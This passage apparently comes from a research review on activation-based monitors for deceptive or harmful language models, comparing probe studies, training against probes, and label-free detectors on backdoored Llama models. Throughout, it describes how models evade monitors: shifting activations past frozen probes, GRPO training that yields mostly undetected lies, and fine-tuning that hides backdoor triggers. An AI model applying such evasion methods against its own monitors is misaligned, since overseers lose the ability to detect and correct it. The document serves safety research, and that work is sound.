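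### A classifier that fails on a new training method

Changing the training method can cause worse problems than a shifted threshold. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) classifies a fine-tune's weight changes without running the model. The features include the size of each change, how evenly its singular values are spread, and how well its main directions line up with those of healthy fine-tunes. A classifier on these features separated healthy fine-tunes from harmful ones with an AUROC of 1.00. Paul made the harmful ones using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two answers, with the human preferences reversed.

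Paul then tested the classifier on weight changes built by a different method, which writes a direction from activation space directly into the weights. The AUROC was 0.00, because every such change scored as less suspicious than every DPO change. The scores separated the two groups, but with the wrong sign, and the developer would need labelled examples from the new method to find that out.

The experiment used only 38 sets of weight changes, and the healthy ones came from ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so the classifier may have learned partly to recognise DPO rather than harm. The changes built by the second method also made the model produce gibberish, which any user would notice. Paul found almost no alignment between the weight directions and the directions that probes use in the activations, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about activation monitors. Like the trait-space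 results, it suggests that a geometric signal needs recalibration for each training method.

### Does misalignment require an internal conflict?

Recalibration works only if the new model still contains the signal the monitor detects. For deception monitors, that signal is usually a conflict between what a model represents and what it outputs. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that a misaligned model may have no such conflict. Unlike a "liar", whose true objective differs from its stated one, a "fanatic" has a single harmful objective that it represents as good.

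If this is right, labels don't solve the problem. A deception probe learns the direction that separates honest examples from lies, and a fanatic's activations should fall on the honest side. Label-free conflict scores have the same weakness. CCS might recover what the model represents as true, but that would match what the model says. Residual rank is based on the assumption that lying makes a hidden state harder to compress, so it too can only work when the model is lying.

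Haralambiev tested the idea on two versions of Mistral 7B, the "liar" and the "fanatic", which gave hostile answers to questions about weight loss 97% and 95% of the time, respectively. A probe for dangerous intent in the middle layers flagged the liar in 96% of cases and the fanatic in 21%, compared with 33% for the unmodified model. Another probe, which read the activations just before the final answer, flagged the liar every time and never flagged the fanatic.

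The probes clearly failed on the fanatic, but a lack of conflict may not be the reason. The probe that read the activations before the final answer is scaled so that deceptive examples average 0 and honest ones average 1. The fanatic scored about 10, which may just mean that its activations were unlike anything in the calibration data. The same probe caught the fanatic every time when the justification for hostility came from a person instead of the model, so the result depends heavily on the exact words.

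Haralambiev also gives a proof that such detection can be computationally infeasible. If the inputs that trigger the bad behaviour look random to anyone without a secret key, no efficient algorithm can identify them from the inputs alone. But a probe also has access to activations, which the model computes using the key. One activation could store whether the trigger is present, and a linear probe could read it. This is why Christiano and colleagues needed program obfuscation in their hardness proof. Haralambiev's proof also doesn't depend on the absence of conflict, since a liar could have the same kind of trigger.

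The more modest claim, that harmful behaviour needn't involve a suppressed truth, is still plausible. Zolfaghari makes a similar distinction between a model that knows the right answer and hides it and one that training simply taught to give wrong answers. Probes separated models trained on wrong answers from models trained on correct ones almost perfectly, but rewording the questions lowered their AUROC to between 0.52 and 0.59. Zolfaghari didn't test whether the models still represented the right answers.

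A monitor can also target something other than conflict. A probe trained on labelled hostile replies would target hostility, and a distance score with a reference set from before the change would target anything unusual. Haralambiev's probes measured intent and belief, so the experiment did not test whether either alternative would have detected the fanatic.

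## Experiments that train a model against supervised probes

In ordinary training, a probe's scores change only as a side effect. Training that also rewards low scores favours any change that lowers them, whether or not the unwanted behaviour stops. Researchers have tried this in several ways, with very different results. One model ended up lying in 93% of its answers, and nearly all of them scored too low to set off the lie detector used in its training. Other models behaved better, and their activations stayed about as easy to read as before.

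### The dispute over training on internals

In March 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that developers should never use "the most forbidden technique", his name for training a model on the output of interpretability tools, which are tools for examining a model's internal workings. Developers need these tools to check for misbehaviour, and a model trained against them may learn to evade them without behaving any better.

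Some companies are pursuing the technique anyway, including Goodfire, where Fel and colleagues work. Goodfire wants to use interpretability tools to shape what a model learns from each training example. In February 2026, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defended research on the technique but left open whether companies should use it on their most capable models. The case for research is that all training rewards some imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and nobody has shown that a proxy computed from activations is worse than one computed from outputs. Activations may even be better for detecting some things, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test.

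Some people worry about training a model against a frozen probe, and others about refitting the probe throughout training. A frozen probe may be easy to evade, but the developer can fit another one afterwards. Refitting throughout training could do more lasting damage, because it might push the model towards activations that no simple probe can read.

### Frozen and updated probes

A team from ETH Zurich and Tübingen tested both versions in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), using probe scores as the only signal to improve behaviour. For harmfulness, they trained two small models that comply with most harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which never learned to refuse, and a copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusals removed by editing the weights. For honesty, they trained Qwen3-14B, which reasons in writing before it answers.

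The team trained the harmfulness probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless completions from a public dataset. Each probe gives every token a score $z(h) = w^\top\phi(h) + b$, and a positive score means "harmful". In a linear probe, $\phi(h)$ is the activation $h$. In a nonlinear probe, $\phi(h) = \text{ReLU}(Eh+e)$, the output of a small extra layer that replaces negative numbers with zero. The team also combined 16 probes on the same layer and counted a token as harmful if any of them scored it positive. They call this combination a *polytope* because the region where all 16 scores are negative has flat sides.

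At each training step, the model answers eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, and the probes score its activations on those answers. Training then changes a LoRA adapter to reduce

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal T}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\;1+z_k(h_t)\big)\;+\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{base}}\,\|\,p_\theta\big),$$

where $\mathcal T$ is the set of tokens in the answers and $K$ is the number of probes. The left-hand term is a hinge loss. It falls to zero once every token scores −1 or less, after which it stops pushing. The right-hand term, the *KL anchor*, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary conversations have moved from the original model's, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Gradients pass through the probes, which is the most direct kind of optimization pressure.

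The team compared frozen probes with two kinds of refitted ones. An *updated* probe continues training from its current weights, using the same 1,500 labelled completions run through the changed model. A *retrained* probe starts from scratch after every step.

The results on 40 separate harmful requests show how much updating the probes mattered. With frozen probes, the probe loss reached zero, but the StrongREJECT harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 for every model and probe type. The score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how much usable harmful content a judge model finds in the answers.

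| Training | Harmfulness, Mistral 7B | Harmfulness, Llama 3 8B without refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Frozen linear probe | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Updated linear probe | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Retrained linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Frozen nonlinear polytope | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Updated nonlinear polytope | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Retrained nonlinear polytope | 0.05 | 0.22 |

The original Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its refusals intact, scores 0.09 on the same requests. The probe-trained models also score low, but they almost never refuse outright. When asked how to make a bomb, the probe-trained Llama model gives a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Other answers contain programs with the harmful part left blank, and many of Mistral's are broken text that repeats words or numbers. The loss penalises activations that look harmful but does not specify what a good answer would be.

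The models mostly kept their ordinary abilities. The team chose checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the original model's average score on three benchmarks, and the models rarely refused harmless requests. Some individual scores fell further, though. For example, Llama's score for following instructions fell from 0.58 to 0.51 with both updated detectors in the table.

The honesty results look better. MASK, a benchmark for honesty under pressure, elicits a model's beliefs and then tests whether the model contradicts them when a prompt pushes it to lie. Training raised Qwen3-14B's honesty from 0.47 to 0.63 with an updated linear probe, 0.70 with a nonlinear polytope and 0.75 with a linear polytope. Its answers stayed coherent. For example, the original model wrote an article with invented evidence that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, while a polytope-trained version responded that the claim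 was false.

These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the team picked each detector's best checkpoint using the same 100 MASK prompts they report results on. With so few prompts, chance alone can easily move a score by 0.05. The comparison also includes only updated detectors, so it doesn't show whether a frozen honesty probe would have failed.

Further training undid the improvement in harmfulness. After fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations, the polytope-trained Llama model's harmfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The same fine-tuning raised the original Llama 3 8B Instruct's harmfulness only from 0.11 to 0.12. A developer using this method would at least have to apply it last or repeat it after every update.

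### Why updating the probe changed the result

The loss pushes down the score of every token the model writes, in answers to both harmful and harmless prompts. The easiest way to lower a frozen probe's scores may therefore be to shift all activations in the direction $-w$, without changing what the model writes. Suppose harmful answers score 2 on average and harmless ones −2. Lowering every score by 3 moves the averages to −1 and −5, so the typical harmful answer meets the target, but the gap between the groups is still 4.

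Updating the probe cancels most of the benefit of that shift, because the probe's labelled examples pass through the same changed model and their activations shift too. If harmful examples now average −1 and harmless ones −5, a new boundary halfway between them would lie at −3 on the old scale, and harmful answers would again be 2 above it. To lower the loss for long, the model has to make its answers more like the harmless examples than the harmful ones, and writing harmless answers is one way to do that.

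The team's plots fit this explanation. In the runs with a frozen probe, harmful and harmless activations moved together across the fixed boundary and remained separable. In the worked example on geometry, the harmful shift turned away from the probe, but here a movement shared by both groups was enough to make the probe fail. If the movement was nearly uniform, resetting the threshold might have restored much of the probe's accuracy. The plots show average scores, which aren't enough to determine how well the old direction still ranked harmful text above harmless text.

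### Can a new probe still read the model?

After training, the team fitted new linear probes. For harmfulness, these had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 on the models trained with updated detectors, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models. For dishonesty, the AUROCs were 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 on the original models. New probes did equally well on models trained against frozen detectors. So the frozen probe failed even though at least one layer still contained the information it was meant to detect.

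These figures are for the best layer only and could hide losses at other layers, so the team fitted a new probe at every layer after every training step. Nearly all layers stayed readable, but in the retrained regime some later layers became harder to read. This is a limited version of what critics of repeated refitting expect. A monitor tied to one of those layers could lose accuracy while the best-layer figure stayed the same.

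A bigger gap in the evidence is that the paper reports no AUROC for the new probes on text identified as the trained model's own. The main test used completions from the labelled dataset, and another used answers written by the original model. The paper does show a new probe's scores on one answer from a trained model, which had turned a harmful request into a dessert recipe. The word "bomb" got the highest scores, but this could simply reflect the word's usual meaning.

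The training lowered probe scores on the model's own answers, but the new probes were evaluated on text written by people or another model. This difference matters because a deployed monitor usually reads a model's activations while the model writes its own answer, and a model might represent harm less clearly when it writes a harmful passage than when it reads one. The models trained against frozen probes would be good for testing this, since they still write plenty of harmful answers.

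The team also checked other kinds of data, where most AUROCs changed by 0.02 or less, though one fell from 0.97 to 0.91 for Mistral trained against the polytope. On MASK, the new honesty probes reached only 0.69 to 0.72, compared with 0.73 on the original model. Training therefore did little damage there, but linear probes were never a good monitor for MASK, the benchmark on which honesty improved most visibly.

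The amount of training was also small. Harmfulness training used 800 answers (50 steps of 16), and the honesty runs lasted at most 30 steps. The team says that robustness under stronger optimization remains an open question. The results are evidence against the claim that training on a probe always ruins later monitoring, but a company's full training run could apply much more optimization pressure.

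### Using a probe to choose between texts

A developer can use a probe only to choose which texts the model should imitate, which avoids passing gradients through the probe. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, compared this with a direct penalty. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model that had received no alignment training, and asked it to reply to toxic comments from the internet.

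To test the direct penalty, Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added a frozen probe's toxicity estimate to the loss. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of toxic replies on 100 test prompts from 22% to 38%, and the penalty reduced this only to 35%, a difference of three replies. The penalised probe's AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 without the penalty, and new probes reached 0.973. Wehner and Fritz think training lowered the scores of toxic and non-toxic replies together and left their order mostly intact. The Zurich and Tübingen plots show the same kind of shift, much of which a new threshold would correct.

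For the indirect method, the original model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 prompts. Wehner and Fritz labelled the reply with the lowest probe score as preferred and the one with the highest as rejected, then used these pairs for preference training with DPO. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%. It fell to 11% when they used a text-based toxicity classifier instead of the probe to choose the pairs.

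Surprisingly, the activations stayed more readable when the probe chose the pairs than when the text classifier did. With pairs chosen by the probe, two probes kept out of training had an AUROC of 0.938, and new probes had 0.926. With pairs chosen by the text classifier, these figures were 0.866 and 0.770, although that training never involved a probe. With pairs chosen by the average of ten probes, both figures were above 0.99.

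Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO on probe-chosen pairs encourages the model to preserve the features that the probe uses. But DPO trains only on the two texts in each pair, so it's unclear why the model would preserve those features only when the probe chooses the pairs. The difference may also be noise, because each result comes from a single run and the trained models give only 11 to 15 toxic replies per 100, so each AUROC may be based on few toxic examples. Still, these probes learn from the model's own replies, which makes them useful evidence on the question the Zurich and Tübingen study leaves open.

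In the Zurich and Tübingen experiments, updated and retrained probes turned by up to about 90° from the original. Wehner and Fritz fitted ten probes to different samples of toxic text on one unchanged model, and the average cosine between their weights was 0.25, which corresponds to an angle of about 76°. Much of a large turn during training could therefore occur because many probe directions work, rather than because the model's representation of the concept moved.

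### When lying pays

The models in those experiments got no reward for toxicity. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a harder case, in which an undetected lie gets more reward than the truth. They generated about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In these conversations, the model has information it could report or deny, such as the fact that an app accidentally recommended unsuitable content to children.

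The lie detector was a logistic regression trained on Llama 3.1 8B's activations from 5% of the conversations. Cundy and Gleave used it to simulate human raters who prefer a pleasant lie unless the detector flags it and they check. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. They turned these values into preferences between answers and trained the model using either DPO on the existing answers or GRPO. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several new answers to each prompt, and training reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. A reward model trained on the simulated preferences provided the scores.

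With GRPO, the trained model lied in 8% of its answers when the detector caught 95% of lies, and in 93% when the detector caught 57%. The lying rate changed quite suddenly at a detection rate of about 70% to 75%. DPO produced no such jump, and its models lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates.

A model that lied indiscriminately would not have gained from these rewards. If the detector catches a share $p$ of lies, the average lie is worth

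$$2(1-p) - p = 2-3p,$$

which is less than the 1 point for the truth whenever $p$ exceeds one third. A detector that catches 57% of typical lies should therefore have made honesty the better policy on average. GRPO still produced a model that mostly lied because its lies weren't typical. They were of a kind that the detector seldom caught. The detection rate measured before training was no guide to the rate afterwards.

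This probably explains why the training method mattered so much. GRPO samples many answers from the model and scores each one, so it can find and reinforce the lies that go undetected. DPO trains on fixed pairs of answers, so new lies are never scored. Consistent with this, a more powerful reward model generally made GRPO-trained models more deceptive, presumably because its scores indicated more accurately which lies would succeed.

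The strength of the KL anchor also affected how much the model lied. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a weak anchor led to undetected lies in around 90% of answers, while a strong one brought lying close to zero. The anchor's strength mattered much less when the detector caught about 90%. An anchor helps because it keeps the model close to a reference model that is already fairly honest. Cundy and Gleave note that developers of reasoning models now use increasingly weak anchors, so this protection may be unavailable where it would be most useful.

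The detector always read the original model's activations on the text, so the trained model could evade it only by changing its wording, not its own activations. The evasion was incomplete, since many of the lies scored well above honest answers and only just below the alarm threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms.

The rewards in this experiment favour undetected lies by design, which makes evasion more likely than it might be in practice. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) therefore uses a more natural programming task, in which models learn to cheat by writing the expected test results into their code instead of solving the problem. Training against deception probes in this setting can leave a model honest, but it can also lead to obfuscation, even though the rewards were not designed to favour deception.

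### Keeping the probe on a frozen copy

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, also kept their reward probes on the original model, but their task rewarded the desired behaviour. They trained Gemma 3 12B to correct its own false claims. Probes first locate factual claims in an answer and estimate which are false. The model then keeps, retracts or corrects each suspect claim, and another probe predicts whether the result is good. The reward is that prediction multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance.

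The full system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in its ordinary answers. Another 13 came from the corrections themselves, and 35 from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of its answer more accurate. Inserting corrections written by the untrained model also helped a lot, so the 58% figure greatly overstates the effect of training on the probe. The model made about as many claims per answer after training as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so the 10-point gain did not come from saying less.

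The reward probe still worked after 360 steps of this training. Prasad and colleagues used it to choose the best of 32 corrections, first with activations from the original model and then with activations from the trained one, and the success rates were almost the same. They conclude that making good corrections was easier to learn than evading the probe, but acknowledge that more training might change this. The comparison comes from a single run. Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final answers, so its mistakes could affect both, although Prasad and colleagues checked some of its labels by hand.

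*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) offers a theoretical defence of separating the probe from what the training changes. Its author agrees with Mowshowitz that the straightforward version of interpretability-in-the-loop training is almost certainly a bad idea for language models. In the design the post defends, the probe's output changes the reward, but the reward cannot directly change the part of the system that the probe reads, so no gradient works directly against the probe's accuracy. The author's example is the human brain, where beliefs about a friend's suffering can trigger a feeling, but the feeling doesn't directly change the beliefs.

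A frozen copy of a language model roughly provides this separation, but it doesn't prevent evasion, as a later footnote to the post makes clear. If a system happens to deceive in a way that goes undetected, the reward will still reinforce that behaviour. This seems to be what happened in Cundy and Gleave's GRPO experiments. Training can't change the frozen copy's activations to suit the probe, but the probe still has to recognise every kind of bad text the model might learn to write.

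### Which conditions favour better behaviour

The experiments used different models and tasks, so the comparison below can only suggest which conditions matter.

| Experiment | Model the probe reads | How the score enters training | Behaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich and Tübingen team, frozen probe | The model in training | Gradient through the probe | Still often harmful |
| Zurich and Tübingen team, updated probe | The model in training | Gradient through the probe | Much less harmful, more honest |
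| Wehner and Fritz, penalty | The model in training | Gradient through the probe | Nearly as toxic as without the penalty |
| Wehner and Fritz, DPO | The original model | Choice between texts | Less toxic |
| Cundy and Gleave, DPO | The original model | Choice between texts | Mostly honest |
| Cundy and Gleave, GRPO, detector catches about 57% of lies | The original model | Reward model trained on the choices | Mostly lies |
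| Cundy and Gleave, GRPO, detector catches about 95% of lies | The original model | Reward model trained on the choices | Mostly honest |
| Prasad and colleagues | The original model | Reward | Fewer false claims, better corrections |

Passing gradients through a frozen probe has had the worst results. Models lowered their probe scores with little improvement in behaviour, and refitting the probe fixed this in the one study that directly compared frozen and refitted probes. Refitting is less relevant when the probe reads only a frozen model, because the activations for a given text never change. The outcome then seems to depend on whether the bad behaviour earns a reward and whether training can search for examples that the probe misses. Both were true of Cundy and Gleave's GRPO models, whose honesty depended on an accurate detector or a strong anchor.

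The type of probe may matter as well. Wehner and Fritz cite reinforcement learning experiments by Gupta and Jenner in which models learned to evade ordinary linear probes but had more difficulty evading probes that use attention or the maximum over tokens. But in the Zurich and Tübingen study, even the nonlinear polytope failed when it was frozen. A more flexible probe is harder to evade by changing a few tokens, but that doesn't protect it if all the activations can shift together.

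Cundy and Gleave also recommend that developers keep some probes out of the model's training and use them only for checking. This works only if the held-out probes make different mistakes from the probe used in training. Two probes with different weights may still miss the same unfamiliar lie if they were trained on the same examples.

### Training a model to stay readable

Training can also reward a model for making bad behaviour *easier* to detect. *Inverting the Most Forbidden Technique*, a LessWrong post, describes an attempt to do this with Llama 3.1 8B. The author trained a linear probe on lies told in role-play, froze it, and then fine-tuned the model to reduce the probe's classification errors. A KL term kept the model's output close to the original model's. In earlier runs without that term, the model quickly stopped producing coherent text.

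After the fine-tuning, the probe did better on held-out role-play examples but worse at detecting other kinds of deception. Before the fine-tuning, it had worked well on simple false statements made under instruction and fairly well on another set of prompted lies. It had never worked on a more realistic scenario in which the model hides insider trading.

Any feature that separates lies from honest answers in the role-play data lowers the loss. Training could therefore make the model represent deception more clearly, or it could strengthen some feature that only role-played lies share. The author gave odds of five to one that the feature was not meaningfully related to deception. Halving the rank of the LoRA adapter, which gives the model fewer ways to fit the examples, recovered only some of the lost generalisation. The results come from one model and one small dataset, and more varied lies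 might have produced a more general signal.

*Obfuscated adversarial training* freezes a monitor and trains the model to keep its activations on harmful inputs triggering that monitor, even under pressure to lower the monitor's score. In two Llama 3.2 models trained this way, the signal the monitor reads lay largely along the probes' directions and was spread across many layers, but strong enough pressure still suppressed it while the harmful behaviour continued. There was no matched model without this training, so it's unclear how much of the signal the training created.

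## Tests of label-free detectors on models that hide harmful behaviour

Most monitors in those training experiments were supervised probes. Researchers have also tested label-free detectors on models that hide something, but the hiding usually comes from a backdoor or an instruction to lie, and nothing pushes the model's activations towards lower detector scores. At least one experiment did change the models' weights to make detection harder.

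### A distance score that survived fine-tuning

In 2025, two researchers tested detectors on backdoored versions of Meta's open models Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. The models produced harmful text when the prompt contained a trigger, which was the name of a plant for Llama-2 and the word "DEPLOYMENT" for Llama-3. The researchers fitted four label-free detectors to each model's internal states on normal prompts: PCA, an autoencoder, Mahalanobis distance and a *variational autoencoder*, which compresses each input into a probability distribution and rebuilds it from a random sample. An ensemble of detectors raised an alarm whenever any one of them did.

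The researchers then fine-tuned the models to make harmful and normal cases look alike internally, and measured the detectors again. These are the results for Llama-3's activations.

| Detector | Harmful cases caught, before | Harmful cases caught, after | AUROC, before | AUROC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 4% | 11% | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Autoencoder | 100% | 17% | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Variational autoencoder | 92% | 17% | 0.78 | 0.41 |
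| Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 100% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Any detector | 100% | 100% | 0.66 | 0.76 |

Fine-tuning did not affect the performance of Mahalanobis distance, but both autoencoders scored slightly worse than chance afterwards. PCA did not work on this model before or after fine-tuning. The researchers trained a new autoencoder on the fine-tuned model in at least one version of the test, so the scores after fine-tuning probably come from refitted monitors. If so, the autoencoders failed for some reason other than having been trained on the original model.

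Mahalanobis distance may do better because of the geometry described earlier. A small remaining difference between harmful and normal activations adds little to an autoencoder's reconstruction error, but it can add a lot to Mahalanobis distance if it lies in a direction where normal activations hardly vary. This is a guess, since the researchers didn't measure where the remaining difference lay. The fine-tuning also didn't penalise Mahalanobis distance itself, so the experiment shows only that the distance can still work after training aimed at something else.

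On Llama-2, every activation detector caught at least 99% of harmful cases before and after fine-tuning. The researchers took the contrast with Llama-3 as a sign that the newer model was better at deception. But a training curve that appears to belong to Llama-2's activations stays flat, which would mean that the fine-tuning never brought the harmful and normal cases closer together. If so, the Llama-2 results don't show whether the detectors would still work if the cases were closer together.

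The autoencoder could also fail just because the backdoor was different. When the researchers gave Llama-2 the backdoor they had used for Llama-3, the autoencoder caught only 23% of harmful cases before any attempt at hiding. Mahalanobis distance caught all of them. Its AUROC was 0.85 before the fine-tuning and 0.86 after.

The researchers ran the same detectors on the models' *attention patterns*, the weights that set how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The fine-tuning improved most of these detectors on Llama-3. The share of harmful cases caught rose from 19% to 96% for PCA, from 3% to 82% for the variational autoencoder and from 81% to 100% for Mahalanobis distance. The researchers concluded that information had moved from a nonlinear form into a linear one. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the training disturbed the harmful cases and made them unusual in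 a new way.

### What the detection rates leave out

The researchers report that detection from activations never fell below 86%, but their table lists 17% for the two autoencoders after fine-tuning and 4% for PCA before it. Their plot captions instead give 67.5% and 65.0% for the autoencoders after fine-tuning. Those may be the shares of normal cases that the detectors correctly passed, since catching 17% of harmful cases and passing about 65% of normal ones would fit the AUROC of 0.41.

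The "accuracy" in the table is the share of harmful cases detected, so a detector that flagged every prompt would score 100%. On Llama-3, Mahalanobis distance scored 100% but also flagged 21% of normal cases. That false-alarm rate is very high for a deployed monitor, and more than twice the 10% that Naagarajan and Streif allowed for theirs.

The AUROCs may also have been computed from yes-or-no alarms instead of the underlying scores. Computed that way, AUROC is the average of the share of harmful cases flagged and the share of normal cases not flagged. For Mahalanobis distance these shares were 100% and 79%, and their average, 89.5%, is almost exactly its AUROC. If the researchers did this throughout, the ensemble's AUROCs on Llama-3 imply that it flagged about 68% of normal cases before the fine-tuning and 48% after.

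The researchers recommend the ensemble as a defence because no training they tried made every detector fail at once. But Mahalanobis distance alone caught every harmful case in every activation test on Llama-3, so adding other detectors could only add false alarms there. In every comparison they report, the ensemble's AUROC was lower than that of its best member. The abstract, which covers five model families, gives the ensemble an AUROC of around 100%, but on the activations of the two Llama models it was between 0.66 and 0.87.

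On Llama-2 with the first backdoor, Mahalanobis distance caught every harmful case but had an AUROC of only 0.63, the lowest of the four detectors. A detector that catches every harmful case must also flag at least a share $1-\text{AUROC}$ of normal cases, which here is 37%. The low AUROC may be due to the small reference set, which had about 2,800 examples for Llama-2, compared with 40,000 for Llama-3. With 2,800 examples, the covariance matrix of 4,096-dimensional activations can't be inverted without some correction.

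It's also unclear what the detectors were reacting to. The reference prompts contained no triggers and the harmful test prompts all did, so an outlier detector could have flagged the test prompts because of an unfamiliar word rather than the harm. The researchers overwrote the attention pattern at each token, and the output changed most when they did this at the trigger, in the middle layers. This shows that the model uses the trigger, which was already fairly clear. A better test would include harmless prompts with equally unusual words.

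The experiment includes no supervised probe, which is its biggest gap as evidence on which kind of monitor lasts longer. A probe trained on the same models might have kept working as well as Mahalanobis distance did, or failed as the autoencoders did.

### Does lying take extra internal work?

A backdoored model is not necessarily lying, and the four detectors do not rely on any assumption about lying. Two other label-free scores are based on the idea that deception makes a model's internal processing more complex.

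The first is residual rank, the score Nyoma proposed in *Rift*. It assumes that a deceptive model has an internal conflict, which is disputed. Even if the assumption holds, a high score could just mean that the answer was wrong.

Nyoma therefore built a control for wrong answers. One copy of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, learned to answer factual questions correctly unless a trigger came first, and wrongly if it did. A second copy, the "naive liar", learned only the wrong answers. On 20 questions kept out of training, the average residual rank was 0.165 for the triggered lies, 0.077 for the naive liar and 0.076 for honest answers. The results were almost the same with a larger GPT-2.

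This is a good design, because a test of deception without such a control would be hard to interpret, but it has two weaknesses. GPT-2 may have known some of the answers before the fine-tuning, and training it to say something else doesn't necessarily erase them, so the naive liar may still know some of the answers. The more serious weakness is that the trigger adds tokens only to the deceptive prompts, and residual rank is very sensitive to length when prompts are short. If all the singular values were equal, going from 10 tokens to 13 would raise residual rank from 0.20 to 0.38. The honest model and the naive liar received prompts of the same form and got nearly the same score, which is what we would see if length explained most of the difference between their scores and the score on the deceptive prompts.

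Another of Nyoma's scores is less open to this objection. It is the number of different words predicted across the upper layers, with one prediction read directly from each layer. In GPT-2 small, predictions changed more from layer to layer during triggered lies, and the score separated these lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.92 and from the naive liar's answers with an AUROC of 0.97. The score doesn't grow with prompt length in any obvious way, although the trigger could still affect it.

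Nyoma then tested three ordinary chat models: two sizes of Qwen2.5 and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. Nyoma told each model to play out a story in which some fact is false, and kept only the facts that the model answered correctly when asked plainly and lied about in the story. The lie had a higher residual rank than the honest answer for every fact kept, which was 18 facts on the smaller Qwen2.5 model, 40 on Qwen2.5-7B and 34 on Phi-3-mini.

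A monitor in use would usually have only one answer, not such a pair. To get the pair, the developer would need some way to draw an honest answer to the same question from a model that may be hiding what it knows. Without it, residual rank can fail to distinguish lying from uncertainty. On the smallest Qwen model, answers made up because the model didn't know the fact averaged 0.208, compared with 0.176 for honest ones. On the 7B model, the averages were 0.198 for honest answers, 0.227 for made-up ones and 0.279 for lies. Phi-3-mini was the only model on which lies separated perfectly from both honest and made-up answers.

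The labels from residual rank could still be useful for training a supervised monitor. Nyoma tried something similar with *steering*, which adds a fixed vector to the activations to change what a model says. Residual rank had labelled every pair correctly, so the vector built from its labels was identical to the one built from the true labels. Even so, steering raised the number of true answers on 20 deceptive prompts only from 7.7 to 10.0, averaged over three runs of GPT-2 small.

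### A score that goes the other way

The second score is *semantic surface area*, which Manson (2025), in *Curved Inference II*, proposes as a way to detect deception that linear probes would miss. It treats the activations for a token as a path through the layers and measures how far the path travels and how much it bends:

$$A' = \sum_i \big(S_i + \gamma\,\kappa_i\big), \qquad S_i = \| U(x_i - x_{i-1}) \|_2 .$$

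Here $x_i$ is the activation after step $i$. Each layer has two steps, so a token in a 28-layer model goes through 56 steps. The matrix $U$ turns an activation into scores for every possible next token, so $S_i$ measures how much a step would change those scores. A step that would not change them has zero length. The curvature $\kappa_i$ measures how sharply the path turns, and Manson sets its weight, $\gamma$, to 1.

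Manson was responding to Anthropic's work on "sleeper agents", a type of backdoored model. Anthropic had found that linear probes trained on small, generic datasets could predict which prompts would trigger the misbehaviour, with AUROCs above 0.99, but warned that the signal might be so clear only because of how the researchers had inserted the backdoor. Manson argues that naturally arising deception would be harder to detect with a linear probe and would show up in the shape of the path instead.

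Manson gave two small models, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, a conversation in which the user asks whether the assistant's earlier recommendation should be disclosed. Five versions of the conversation contained different private "thoughts" from the assistant, ranging from honest to malicious. Each model wrote 100 answers to each version. Three other language models rated each answer's transparency and classified it as explanatory, evasive or manipulative.

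Evasive answers usually had a lower surface area than explanatory ones. With the deceptive version of the prompt, Llama's least transparent answers averaged 1,276, compared with 2,971 for moderately transparent answers and 2,396 for the most transparent. A deception monitor based on this score would therefore have to flag low values. This fits poorly with the idea that deception takes extra work, but it doesn't directly contradict *Rift*, because the two scores measure different things and an evasive answer isn't always a lie. Still, a developer who relied on theory alone might well have flagged high values instead. Finding the right direction required labels, in the form of ratings of the answers.

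The evidence for the score is also rather limited. The three averages for Llama come from 40, 5 and 2 answers, because Manson kept only those on which all three raters agreed. Before that filter, the raters often disagreed, with Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) between 0.31 and 0.52. The raters classed nearly all of Gemma's remaining answers as evasive and untransparent (60 of 63 for the honest prompt and all 61 for the deceptive one), which leaves almost no other answers to compare them with.

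After filtering, the p-value for transparency under Gemma's honest prompt fell from 0.555 to 0.048. Manson emphasizes this result and takes it as proof that noisy ratings had hidden a real pattern. But the filtered comparison is between 60 answers and 3, and with about 20 main tests and no correction for multiple testing, we would expect one p-value below 0.05 by chance.

The results on Llama are stronger, and most are unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between explanatory and evasive answers was 1.02 to 4.15 standard deviations, depending on the prompt. If the scores were normally distributed, these gaps would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.76 to 0.998. The gap for Gemma's malicious prompt was 0.28 standard deviations, which would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.58. These AUROCs are only rough estimates because Manson found that the scores weren't normally distributed.

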